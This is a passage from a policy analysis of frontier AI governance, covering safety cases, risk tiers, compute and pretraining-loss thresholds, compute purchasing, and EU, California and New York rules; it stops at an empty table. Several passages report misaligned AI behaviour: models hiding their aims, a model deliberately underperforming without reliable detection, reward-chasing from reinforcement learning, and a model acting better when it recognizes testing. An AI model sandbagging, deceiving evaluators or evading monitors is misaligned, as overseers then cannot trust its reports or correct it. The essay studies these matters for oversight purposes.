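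*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts who wanted AI companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. They thought hacking was a promising place to start, because organisations already report attacks and AI will probably cause small harms there before large ones. For some other risks, they thought the error bars would be unacceptably large and recommended describing a set of representative scenarios instead. They also wanted companies to assign a model to a risk tier before training it, which would require estimating its future capabilities.

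A wide range may cover more than one tier. In an illustration by Caputo and colleagues, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable. Suppose experts give a 90 percent range from 0.5 to 6 percent, and the company sets its limit at 5 percent. If the range is lognormal, the median is 1.7 percent and the average is 2.3 percent. Both are acceptable, but the top of the range is not. The company therefore has to say in advance which number decides the tier, because otherwise it can choose whichever gives the answer it wants.

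In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to put a number on confidence in a whole safety argument, which claimed that a model could not give much help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, though the attempt could improve the case. They also suggested making the estimates more reproducible by having language models act as a panel of experts. But if the panel were copies of one model, they would share its mistakes, so their agreement would be little evidence that the estimates were right.

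Multiplying probabilities can mislead here too. If a safety case needs eight claims to be true and a reviewer is 95 percent confident of each, the reviewer's confidence in all eight is only 66 percent if the doubts are independent. If all the doubts come from the same source, it could be as high as 95 percent. Shared errors make this kind of argument stronger than multiplication suggests, whereas they make layers of safeguards weaker. A reviewer needs to know how the claims depend on one another as well as how likely each is.

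### Should the case begin before training?

Feakins and colleagues think most work on AI safety cases has started too late. In their view, researchers have mainly argued that a finished model is safe because tests found no dangerous behavior. An aircraft is safe because of the engineering decisions people made throughout its development, and not crashing during testing is only part of the evidence. They want developers to identify hazards at the start, record what they did about each one, and keep the case up to date until they retire the system.

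The example covers two hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and models that hide their real aims. For each, it sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. A developer might change the training data to limit what a model learns about weapons, train the model to refuse harmful requests, then add safeguards for the requests that still get through. Someone must also decide whether to accept the remaining risk. British practice requires companies to reduce risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

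This criticism is strongest for cases that rely only on a model failing dangerous-capability tests, but it is less clear what should replace those tests. Aircraft engineers know a great deal about how metal fails, but nobody yet knows which training decisions reliably produce a trustworthy model, and Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from other industries will be hard to apply to AI. Starting the safety case before training would also make ranges more necessary, because there is no model to test yet and the developer has to argue from a forecast of what it will be able to do.

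People may also write safety cases to justify what they already want to do. Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good case records evidence gathered throughout development, and that "paper safety" results when people do it badly. Clymer and colleagues had suggested that reviewers should also read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected risk cases, which their inventors meant to replace safety cases. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that an opposing argument is useless to a reviewer.

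### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has since adopted parts of both proposals. On September 28, 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

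According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, the documentation should cover three layers of protection: training the model in ways that don't reward bad behaviour, containing it in a secure environment, and monitoring what it does. Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The reviewers include the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any reviewer can veto the run. The dissent report is much like a risk case, though its author works for the same company and may share the training team's blind spots.

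The guidelines also say what should end a case. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company should also have a plan to pause all affected runs at once if it discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. These conditions are sensible and would catch some failures that no capability test could, but Bu does not describe any condition that is triggered by a model reaching a given level of capability.

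A training run needs such a level more than a finished model does, because training is meant to make the model more capable. Suppose a developer starts with a model that has a 10-hour horizon and forecasts that training will raise it to between 20 and 50 hours. If security experts have tested the containment only against attackers comparable to a 40-hour model, the safety case does not cover the top of the forecast range. The developer could strengthen the containment before starting, or it could start now and stop at 40 hours, with a margin for improvement between tests. If it had used a point forecast of 30 hours, it would not have noticed the problem.

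OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. By November, it required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Each review gives the company an occasion to rewrite the safety case, since a model that is safe in a sealed environment may not be safe with a million users.

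### Does any published case say where it fails?

No published safety case for a frontier model appears to include a measured capability level at which its whole argument fails. Anthropic's August 2026 argument about misaligned models comes close in one respect by listing the possibility of stronger hidden capabilities as a limitation. But readers can't tell from that how much stronger those capabilities would have to be for the argument to fail.

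Some companies have published thresholds for parts of their safety arguments. OpenAI's indicative thresholds for Critical biological capability are the clearest example. Astra came close to one of them, so readers can see that a modest improvement would weaken OpenAI's claim that the model is below Critical. But crossing one threshold would not by itself change the designation. Anthropic's 2023 promise to test again after a fourfold increase in effective compute also limited how long each assessment could stand, until the company loosened that promise.

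The companies have some good reasons for leaving the level out. Their tests may saturate before a model reaches it, and a single number would not reflect abilities that the tests don't cover. A developer could allow for both by writing, "This case lapses if the top of our estimate passes 40 hours, or if our tests can no longer give an upper limit." A less respectable reason is that a stated level would oblige the company to act when its model reached it, creating the same pressure that Karnofsky felt under Anthropic's earlier thresholds.

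OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a series of thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not set the exact threshold. The company suggests tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity alone would be a poor trigger for ending a safety case because, like other measures of pretraining, it misses what a model later learns from reinforcement learning.

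## What range should compute limits and compute plans assume?

Legislators who want safety rules to cover only the most capable AI models need a test that a company can apply before it trains one. Many have chosen training compute, since companies have to plan it anyway. But nobody can tell from the number of operations (FLOP) alone what the finished model can do. Anyone who sets a compute threshold is therefore forecasting that, for as long as the rule stays in force, models below it will be fairly harmless and many above it won't be.

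Companies make a related forecast when they order data centres. They commit the money a year or more before they know how many customers they will have or how capable the models they run there will be.

### From a handful of models to hundreds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider then has extra safety duties. When the Act passed in 2024, only a handful of models exceeded that threshold. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice covers these duties. In 2025, the independent experts who led its drafting warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

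One company can train many models, so the two numbers don't necessarily conflict. The experts worried that the Act targets risks specific to the most advanced models, while a fixed compute threshold gradually covers models far behind the frontier. They suggested that the Commission raise the threshold, let companies contest the presumption quickly, or consider capabilities as well as compute.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast, with 90 percent intervals, that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. The top of each range is about three times the bottom, but a legislator who wants to cover only a handful of models doesn't need a narrower range to see that a 10^25 threshold is too low, since even the low end is 103 models.

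Such forecasts rely on outside estimates of how much compute past models used, and an error in those estimates could affect every model at once. If they were all three times too high, and the count falls smoothly between the two thresholds, the middle of the forecast for 10^25 would drop from about 180 models to about 120, but the experts' warning would still hold.

### Frontier models below the line

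Outside estimates seem to have been too high, at least for Anthropic. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relays a disclosure by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a commenter who publishes detailed compute estimates wrote that he had put the first training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now thinks several of them took less than 10^26, so his estimate for those would be at least three times too high. He also pointed out that because Kaplan said only "most", Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

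The disclosure matters because California and New York use 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models in their AI safety laws. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that this threshold can exclude capable models. He said the Hugging Face break-in had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on the threshold alone. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP.

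McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. That makes the proposal more credible, though the efficiency claim also promotes Anthropic.

### How far does a fixed threshold drift?

Better algorithms are the main reason a compute threshold goes out of date. If a given ability takes C FLOP when a law passes, and algorithms become a times more efficient each year, then t years later the same ability takes

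C / a^t

The table applies this to an ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start.

| Algorithmic gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 4.5x | 2.2 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After two years, the threshold is 9 times too high at the 3x rate and 36 times too high at the 6x rate. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) is the source of the middle rate, about 4.5x a year for algorithmic progress on practical tasks. It leaves room for substantially higher estimates, but its guess for past progress on text prediction alone is somewhat below 3x.

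These calculations assume that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains why this may be wrong. An algorithm could multiply compute efficiency by 2 in a tiny training run and by 1,000 in a huge one, and one recent analysis attributes most apparent progress in pretraining to a few algorithms of this kind. Suppose two years of progress multiply efficiency by 9 at 10^25 FLOP but only by 3 at 10^24. A developer would then need about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP to match what 10^25 FLOP achieved two years earlier, so the threshold would drift by a factor of 4.4 instead of 9. Small developers would gain less from new methods than the table implies.

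Limiting compute doesn't stop the drift either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines which past innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. Even a cap of eight high-end chips, or of the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could have allowed half of them.

This makes it harder to enforce an international agreement by watching large data centres. At about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a typical figure for Nvidia's H100 chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 chips a hundred days. Two years later, the same result would take about 3,200 chips at the 3x rate or 800 at the 6x rate, and 800 chips are much easier to hide. backslashN made a similar point about *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown. The plan makes new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors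 can monitor every computing cluster big enough to use them dangerously. The estimates in the reply under that post suggest there is still some time, because a model like Fable 5 might take 10^26 FLOP even with this year's better methods.

### Should the threshold rise or fall?

The EU's experts worried that a fixed threshold would cover too many models, while McCandlish worries that one will cover too few. Both can be right, because they want the threshold to serve different purposes.

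If a law is meant to catch models that can help someone make a biological weapon, its compute threshold should fall as training a model with that capability takes less compute. At the 3x rate, the threshold would fall from 10^25 to about 10^24 after two years. If the law is meant to catch whichever models are the most advanced, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute had grown by about 4.2x a year. At that rate, the threshold would rise to about 1.8 × 10^26 after two years, roughly 160 times the threshold for the first kind of law.

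Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that 14 to 16 models a year would qualify, which would suit the drafters of the EU code quite well. But when someone trained a bigger model, an existing one could fall below the threshold while being just as dangerous as before. Companies also usually keep their training compute secret, so a developer might not know what the threshold was.

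For dangers that don't depend on the frontier, legislators should plan for the fast end of the range of algorithmic progress. The EU's experts suggested reviewing the code about every two years. If a legislature reviewed its compute threshold on the same schedule, it would have to set the threshold 9 to 36 times below the level that worried it, so that the threshold would still be low enough two years later. This would cover many harmless models at first, but the burden would be small if companies that crossed the threshold only had to report the model and run some quick tests. The expensive duties could then depend on the results of those tests.

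### A limit on pretraining loss

In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring models by how well they predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should track progress on that task. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average

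L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(the token that actually comes next)

over N tokens it has not seen before, and its perplexity is e^L. A lower loss is better. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904 on a set of OpenAI's own code, which, with natural logarithms, makes it about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. The loss of GPT-6.2 Astra was 0.761, and that of an unreleased model from November was 0.732.

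Unlike most benchmarks, loss doesn't saturate easily, and a developer can measure it before the model begins reinforcement learning. It also reflects gains from better algorithms, which a count of operations doesn't capture. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

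He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. How soon OpenAI might get there depends heavily on which trend one extends. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Starting from 0.732 in November, the two rates give these waiting times:

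| Rate of improvement | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 a year (since February 2026) | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| 0.022 a year (2022 to early 2026) | 17 months | 28 months |

The bracket runs from about February 2027 to early 2029. The fast rate comes from less than a year of data, and OpenAI has said its test set is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worried that the sudden bend in the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is. Until more data shows whether the fast rate is real, a developer that needs a year to build better monitoring should probably assume that it is, and plan to wait at the limit if the monitoring isn't ready.

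A limit of 0.70 would depend on a forecast, as the 10^25 FLOP limit does. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki doesn't claim to know either, which is a reason to set the first limit before the window rather than inside it.

Developers would also have to agree on how to measure loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This spreads the same uncertainty about a passage over more tokens and makes Anthropic's loss per token look lower. For example, if two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,000 on a passage, and one splits it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and several OpenAI employees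 replied that such adjustments were easy.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan answered Pachocki on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and arguing that loss alone would make a poor limit. To show how much it misses of what models learn from reinforcement learning, he compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, gives these figures:

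| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so a GPT model's loss can't be compared with a Claude model's. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, more than twice the 9.5-point gain from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

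GPT-4.5 is an even more awkward case, because a limit of 0.89 would have blocked it and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz observes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. So a limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time, including the invention of reasoning models.

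Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. Low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a model can't be assumed safe just because its loss is high. A faster fall in loss also doesn't always bring a matching speedup in capability. According to 机器之心, METR's analysis found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but its capability scores had sped up much less.

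He also worries that a limit on pretraining could lead developers to put a smaller pretrained model through much heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models behaved better. Misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

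This evidence is thin, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Stronger pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan hopes that better models will also be better monitors, but nobody has shown which of these effects is larger.

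### Gaming the measure

A company could also make its loss look worse without making its model much less useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. If the model gives Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test data makes its loss infinite, although the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this at once, but might struggle to tell gaming from ordinary research if the company instead changed how it splits text into tokens or trained the model to predict several tokens at a time.

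Kaplan lists similar tricks, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, and adds that a company would lose almost nothing by using them, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. That is a good argument for testing finished models, but a finished model may do badly on purpose, which is mostly not a problem when measuring pretraining loss. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on purpose and could not reliably detect it.

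Kaplan therefore wants to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with three other measures: a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants independent evaluators inside the companies to check the numbers. These evaluators would need access to unreleased models, which can be well ahead of public ones. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model.

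A company that uses several measures still has to decide what happens when they disagree. If it acts only once all four have crossed their limits, it will act later than it would under Pachocki's proposal. If it acts as soon as any one of them has, it will have more false alarms, but a gap in one measure will matter less.

### Progress that builds up under a cap

Suppose developers agree on a compute limit and keep to it for a year. Their researchers go on finding better algorithms, which the developers can't yet use in a big training run. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. If someone leaks or steals the algorithms, other developers can use them immediately. If the limit ends, the developers who kept to it can quickly catch up with where they would have been.

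By the same calculations as for the thresholds above, growth of 3x a year would create an overhang of 3x in effective compute under a one-year cap and 9x under a two-year cap. At 6x a year, the overhangs would be 6x and 36x. A developer that loosened a two-year cap in a single step could face a bigger jump in capability than its safeguards were built for. It would do better to raise the limit in small steps and test its models after each one. The true overhang might be smaller, because researchers can't test ideas at full scale under a cap.

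Larsen and colleagues still see value in a cap. Slower progress now gives more time for safety work, and the overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of that time. They support Pachocki's proposal as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, but they like other options better. They would much prefer a version that also limited research on pretraining algorithms. They think it's plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a cap on loss would come too late to prevent that.

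In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected more strongly to Pachocki's proposal. He thinks any limit on the capability of trained models is a bad way to slow AI, because algorithmic improvements keep accumulating and China may steal them. He would rather limit the compute that companies use for research.

### Limits on research computing

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, had already proposed something similar. American AI companies would use, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they would publish, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. The government would measure capabilities and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast or too slow, so the rule wouldn't depend on an accurate first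 forecast.

They also described two alternatives. One would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The other would have outside assessors enforce a limit on risk, such as less than 1 percent existential risk a month. The risk limit comes closest to what regulators care about, but the example would permit a risk of about 11 percent over a year, which few people would call acceptable if they saw the annual figure.

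*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how auditors could check such shares from a company's records of what its chips were doing. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's compute without pacing and 20 percent with it.

But a fixed share also allows more compute over time, because the total keeps growing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. If a company's compute grew as fast as Anthropic's spending, and its researchers' share were cut from 66 to 20 percent, they would be back to their original amount of compute in about ten months. They would still have less than a third of what they would have had without the cut. To keep research compute level,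 a regulator would have to cut the share to a quarter of its previous value every year.

Amodei has asked for legislation that includes "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, as well as measures to pace the frontier. He has also suggested that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. A delay measured in days is easy to check, but its effect depends on the rate of progress. If effective compute grows 9x a year, it grows by a factor of 1.2 in 30 days. If it grows 81x a year, the 30-day factor is 1.4.

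### Buying compute before the demand exists

Amodei has spoken more openly about ranges when discussing money. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025, he described a "cone of uncertainty" around Anthropic's revenue. He couldn't tell whether it would be $20 billion or $50 billion a year later, but data centres take so long to build that he already had to decide how much compute to buy for early 2027. Anthropic would have to turn customers away if he bought too little, and might not be able to pay if he bought too much. He said he planned for the low side.

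In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but that the company could not buy compute as if this would continue. If growth came a year late, or was only fivefold, Anthropic could go bankrupt. He had instead bought enough compute to benefit from quite strong growth while keeping the company out of trouble unless things went badly.

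Other leaders worry more about investing too little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that having too little computing power was a more likely and more serious risk for his company than having too much. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in 2024 that underinvesting was by far the greater risk. Their statements are partly sales pitches, since both men had very large spending plans to defend.

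Companies with the same forecast of demand could still buy different amounts of compute because, as in the newsvendor problem, the right amount depends on how the loss from buying too much compares with the loss from buying too little. Suppose each dollar of compute that a company lacks costs it $1 in profit. A company with many other uses for spare chips might lose only 25 cents on each unused dollar, so it should plan for the 80th percentile of demand, since 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A company that could go bankrupt might treat each unused dollar as a loss of $4 and plan for the 20th percentile.

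Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter. If that rate keeps growing 4x a year, it will reach $640 billion in two years. At 3x a year, You's figure for OpenAI's growth, it would reach $360 billion. A company that signs two-year contracts has to choose an amount in that range or pay for the right to change the order later.

### Do companies plan safeguards the same way?

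Anthropic's safety roadmap gives single target dates, and the company has not published uncertainty ranges for them. But it has sometimes prepared safeguards early, just as it would reserve chips for customers who might not come. In 2025, for example, it prepared stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model would need them.

A careful company should plan its compute purchases towards the slow end of the range and its safeguards towards the fast end. Buying compute for the low side of demand protects the company from bankruptcy, but timing safeguards for slow progress exposes the public to the risks of fast progress. The two assumptions are consistent because each is the cautious one for its plan. The company has a strong incentive to get its purchases right because it bears the loss, but much of the harm from late safeguards falls on other people.

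A company's chip orders give outsiders a rough check on its safety plans. If it has tens of billions of dollars in commitments that it can meet only if its models keep improving quickly, it can't reasonably treat rapid improvement as too unlikely to prepare for. The check is rough because most of the new chips may serve customers who use existing models, and revenue can grow without models gaining dangerous new abilities.

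The two plans also draw on the same chips. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra took about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitored. A company that had promised all its capacity to customers and researchers would have to cut that work by about a sixth to monitor on this scale. Its compute order determines, a year or more ahead, how much monitoring it can run, so the order needs to include the high end of what its safeguards might use.

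Large orders also make pauses more expensive. At $10 billion a quarter, six weeks of Anthropic's computing costs about $4.6 billion. The company's delay to its next pretraining run need not waste nearly that much, because it can use the chips to serve customers or run safety experiments. But a company that has planned such work will find it easier to pause than one whose chips would sit idle.

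## What do regulators require, and can a range be enforced?

Regulators have a reason to check how companies plan their safeguards, because the public bears much of the harm when safeguards come late. The European Union goes furthest, as its code of practice for general-purpose AI says a company must estimate when its models will reach the next level of danger. The company may give that estimate as a range. California and New York have laws on safety frameworks, but they don't require a forecast.

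A range is hard to enforce unless someone has tied an action to a particular point in it.

### The forecast in the EU Code

Companies sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice voluntarily, but those that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, contains the rules on forecasting. For hacking, biological weapons and other serious risks, a signatory must divide its models' abilities into measurable systemic risk tiers, including at least one beyond what the model can already do. It must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

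Under Measure 1.1, the estimate "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", so a single date would seem to comply too. The company also has to justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. It may use forecasts made jointly with other companies. Once a model is on the market, the company must make its best efforts to collect information relevant to the estimate.

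The estimate doesn't trigger anything by itself. The chapter sets no date by which work on the next tier's safeguards must begin, and one of its recitals (introductory clauses that guide interpretation) describes information about future developments as "subject to change". But the estimate can matter indirectly under Measure 4.2, which requires a company to act before it goes ahead with a model if the risks are unacceptable, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be. Suppose a company has told the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules, that it sees a one in four chance of crossing the next tier within three months. It would struggle to argue that the crossing was unforeseeable.

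Another recital invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. Signatories accept that they should extrapolate current trends in AI research and adoption when they identify risks, which makes it harder to omit a risk just because no current model poses it. However, the recital doesn't specify which trend to extrapolate, and the time-horizon forecasts for November 2026 ranged from 19 to 93 hours depending on that choice.

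### A safety margin without a number

Measure 4.1 requires a company to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, for tests that understate its ability, and for safeguards that people get around or switch off. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in filtering shows why the last of these matters.

The chapter requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no size or method. The earlier calculation of how far below the danger point a developer should act gave margins from 3x to 243x, depending on the pace of progress and how long the safeguards took. A company could defend a figure at either end by choosing its assumptions. But it must report to the AI Office, for each model, the margins it used and the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for safety would fail. If companies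 do this properly, the AI Office now receives the kind of failure condition that published safety cases lack.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the framework it prepared under the Code, gives one example of a margin. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. This is a sensible allowance for weak tests, but it does little to account for growth in capabilities after the tests. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, but the summary doesn't give the size of OpenAI's allowance for progress in between.

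### Who has published a timeline?

By February 2026 the Code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Signatories must give the AI Office their full frameworks, so the office may know much more than the public does.

OpenAI's public summary has no timeline for any risk. Its hacking tiers stop at Tier 3, which has almost the same definition as the Critical level that OpenAI assigned to GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI published the summary in May, before it knew how capable Astra was. The Code requires a tier that the model has not yet reached, because otherwise there is nothing to forecast, so OpenAI now seems to need a fourth tier.

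Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations under California's law and other regulation, and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The closest thing to a timeline in its voluntary documents is the earliest plausible date for automated research, given in its roadmap.

For a 2024 paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind hired professional forecasters to predict when models would get high scores. The forecasters expected many of the abilities to appear between 2025 and 2029. Google DeepMind's current framework relies more on the company's own judgement. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the April 2026 version as an improvement but finds external accountability limited.

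A company that wanted to comply more fully could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). For each risk, the template has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates for reaching the next tier, followed by blanks for the justification, assumptions and main uncertainties. In METR's sample tier for automated AI research, a model can complete machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, with a success rate of 50%.

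Suppose a company had filled in the template when METR updated it in August 2025, using the time horizon as a rough stand-in for this tier. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, so reaching eight hours would take

log₂(480 / 137) ≈ 1.8 doublings

At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, models would reach an eight-hour time horizon in late July 2026. At 109 days, METR's earlier estimate for models since 2024, they would reach it around February 20. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on February 5, before either date. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough. But a company that planned for the fast end of the range would have been about two weeks late, while one that planned for the middle would have been about three months late.

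Even if every company provided timelines, the AI Office would have trouble comparing them, because each company defines its own tiers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the companies' tests are also hard to compare, because they use different methods and baselines and report results differently.

### Pooling the companies' forecasts

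The AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories in February 2026 to help them apply the Code consistently. On March 27 the taskforce discussed pooling the companies' forecasts anonymously once or twice a year. Anonymity should make companies more candid, since none would have to tell its rivals or investors how soon it expects a dangerous model.

The method of pooling matters a great deal, though. Suppose one company sees a 40 percent chance that it will cross a hacking tier within a year, and four others each put their own chance at 5 percent. The median forecast is 5 percent and the average is 12 percent. But a regulator mostly wants to know the chance that anybody crosses. If the five outcomes are independent, that is

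1 − 0.6 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 51 percent

If they tend to happen together, it is somewhat lower, but it can't be below 40 percent. A pooled median would make the danger look ten times less likely than this. The AI Office could avoid the problem by also asking every company when the first company will cross a common threshold.

It isn't clear what became of the idea. The taskforce met again on July 17. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, a summary from a civil society project, covers clauses about competitors and the monitoring of released models but doesn't mention forecasts. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reports that the AI Office presented a review of technological developments to an advisory forum in November. The review covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. This suggests the office is now tracking the frontier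 itself, which may matter more than surveying the companies.

The Commission also has legal powers it lacked when the companies signed. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An incident gives investigators specific facts to ask about, which a forecast usually doesn't.

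### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that sets out their capability thresholds and safeguards. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban and follows California's law closely, but companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

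| | EU AI Act and Code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
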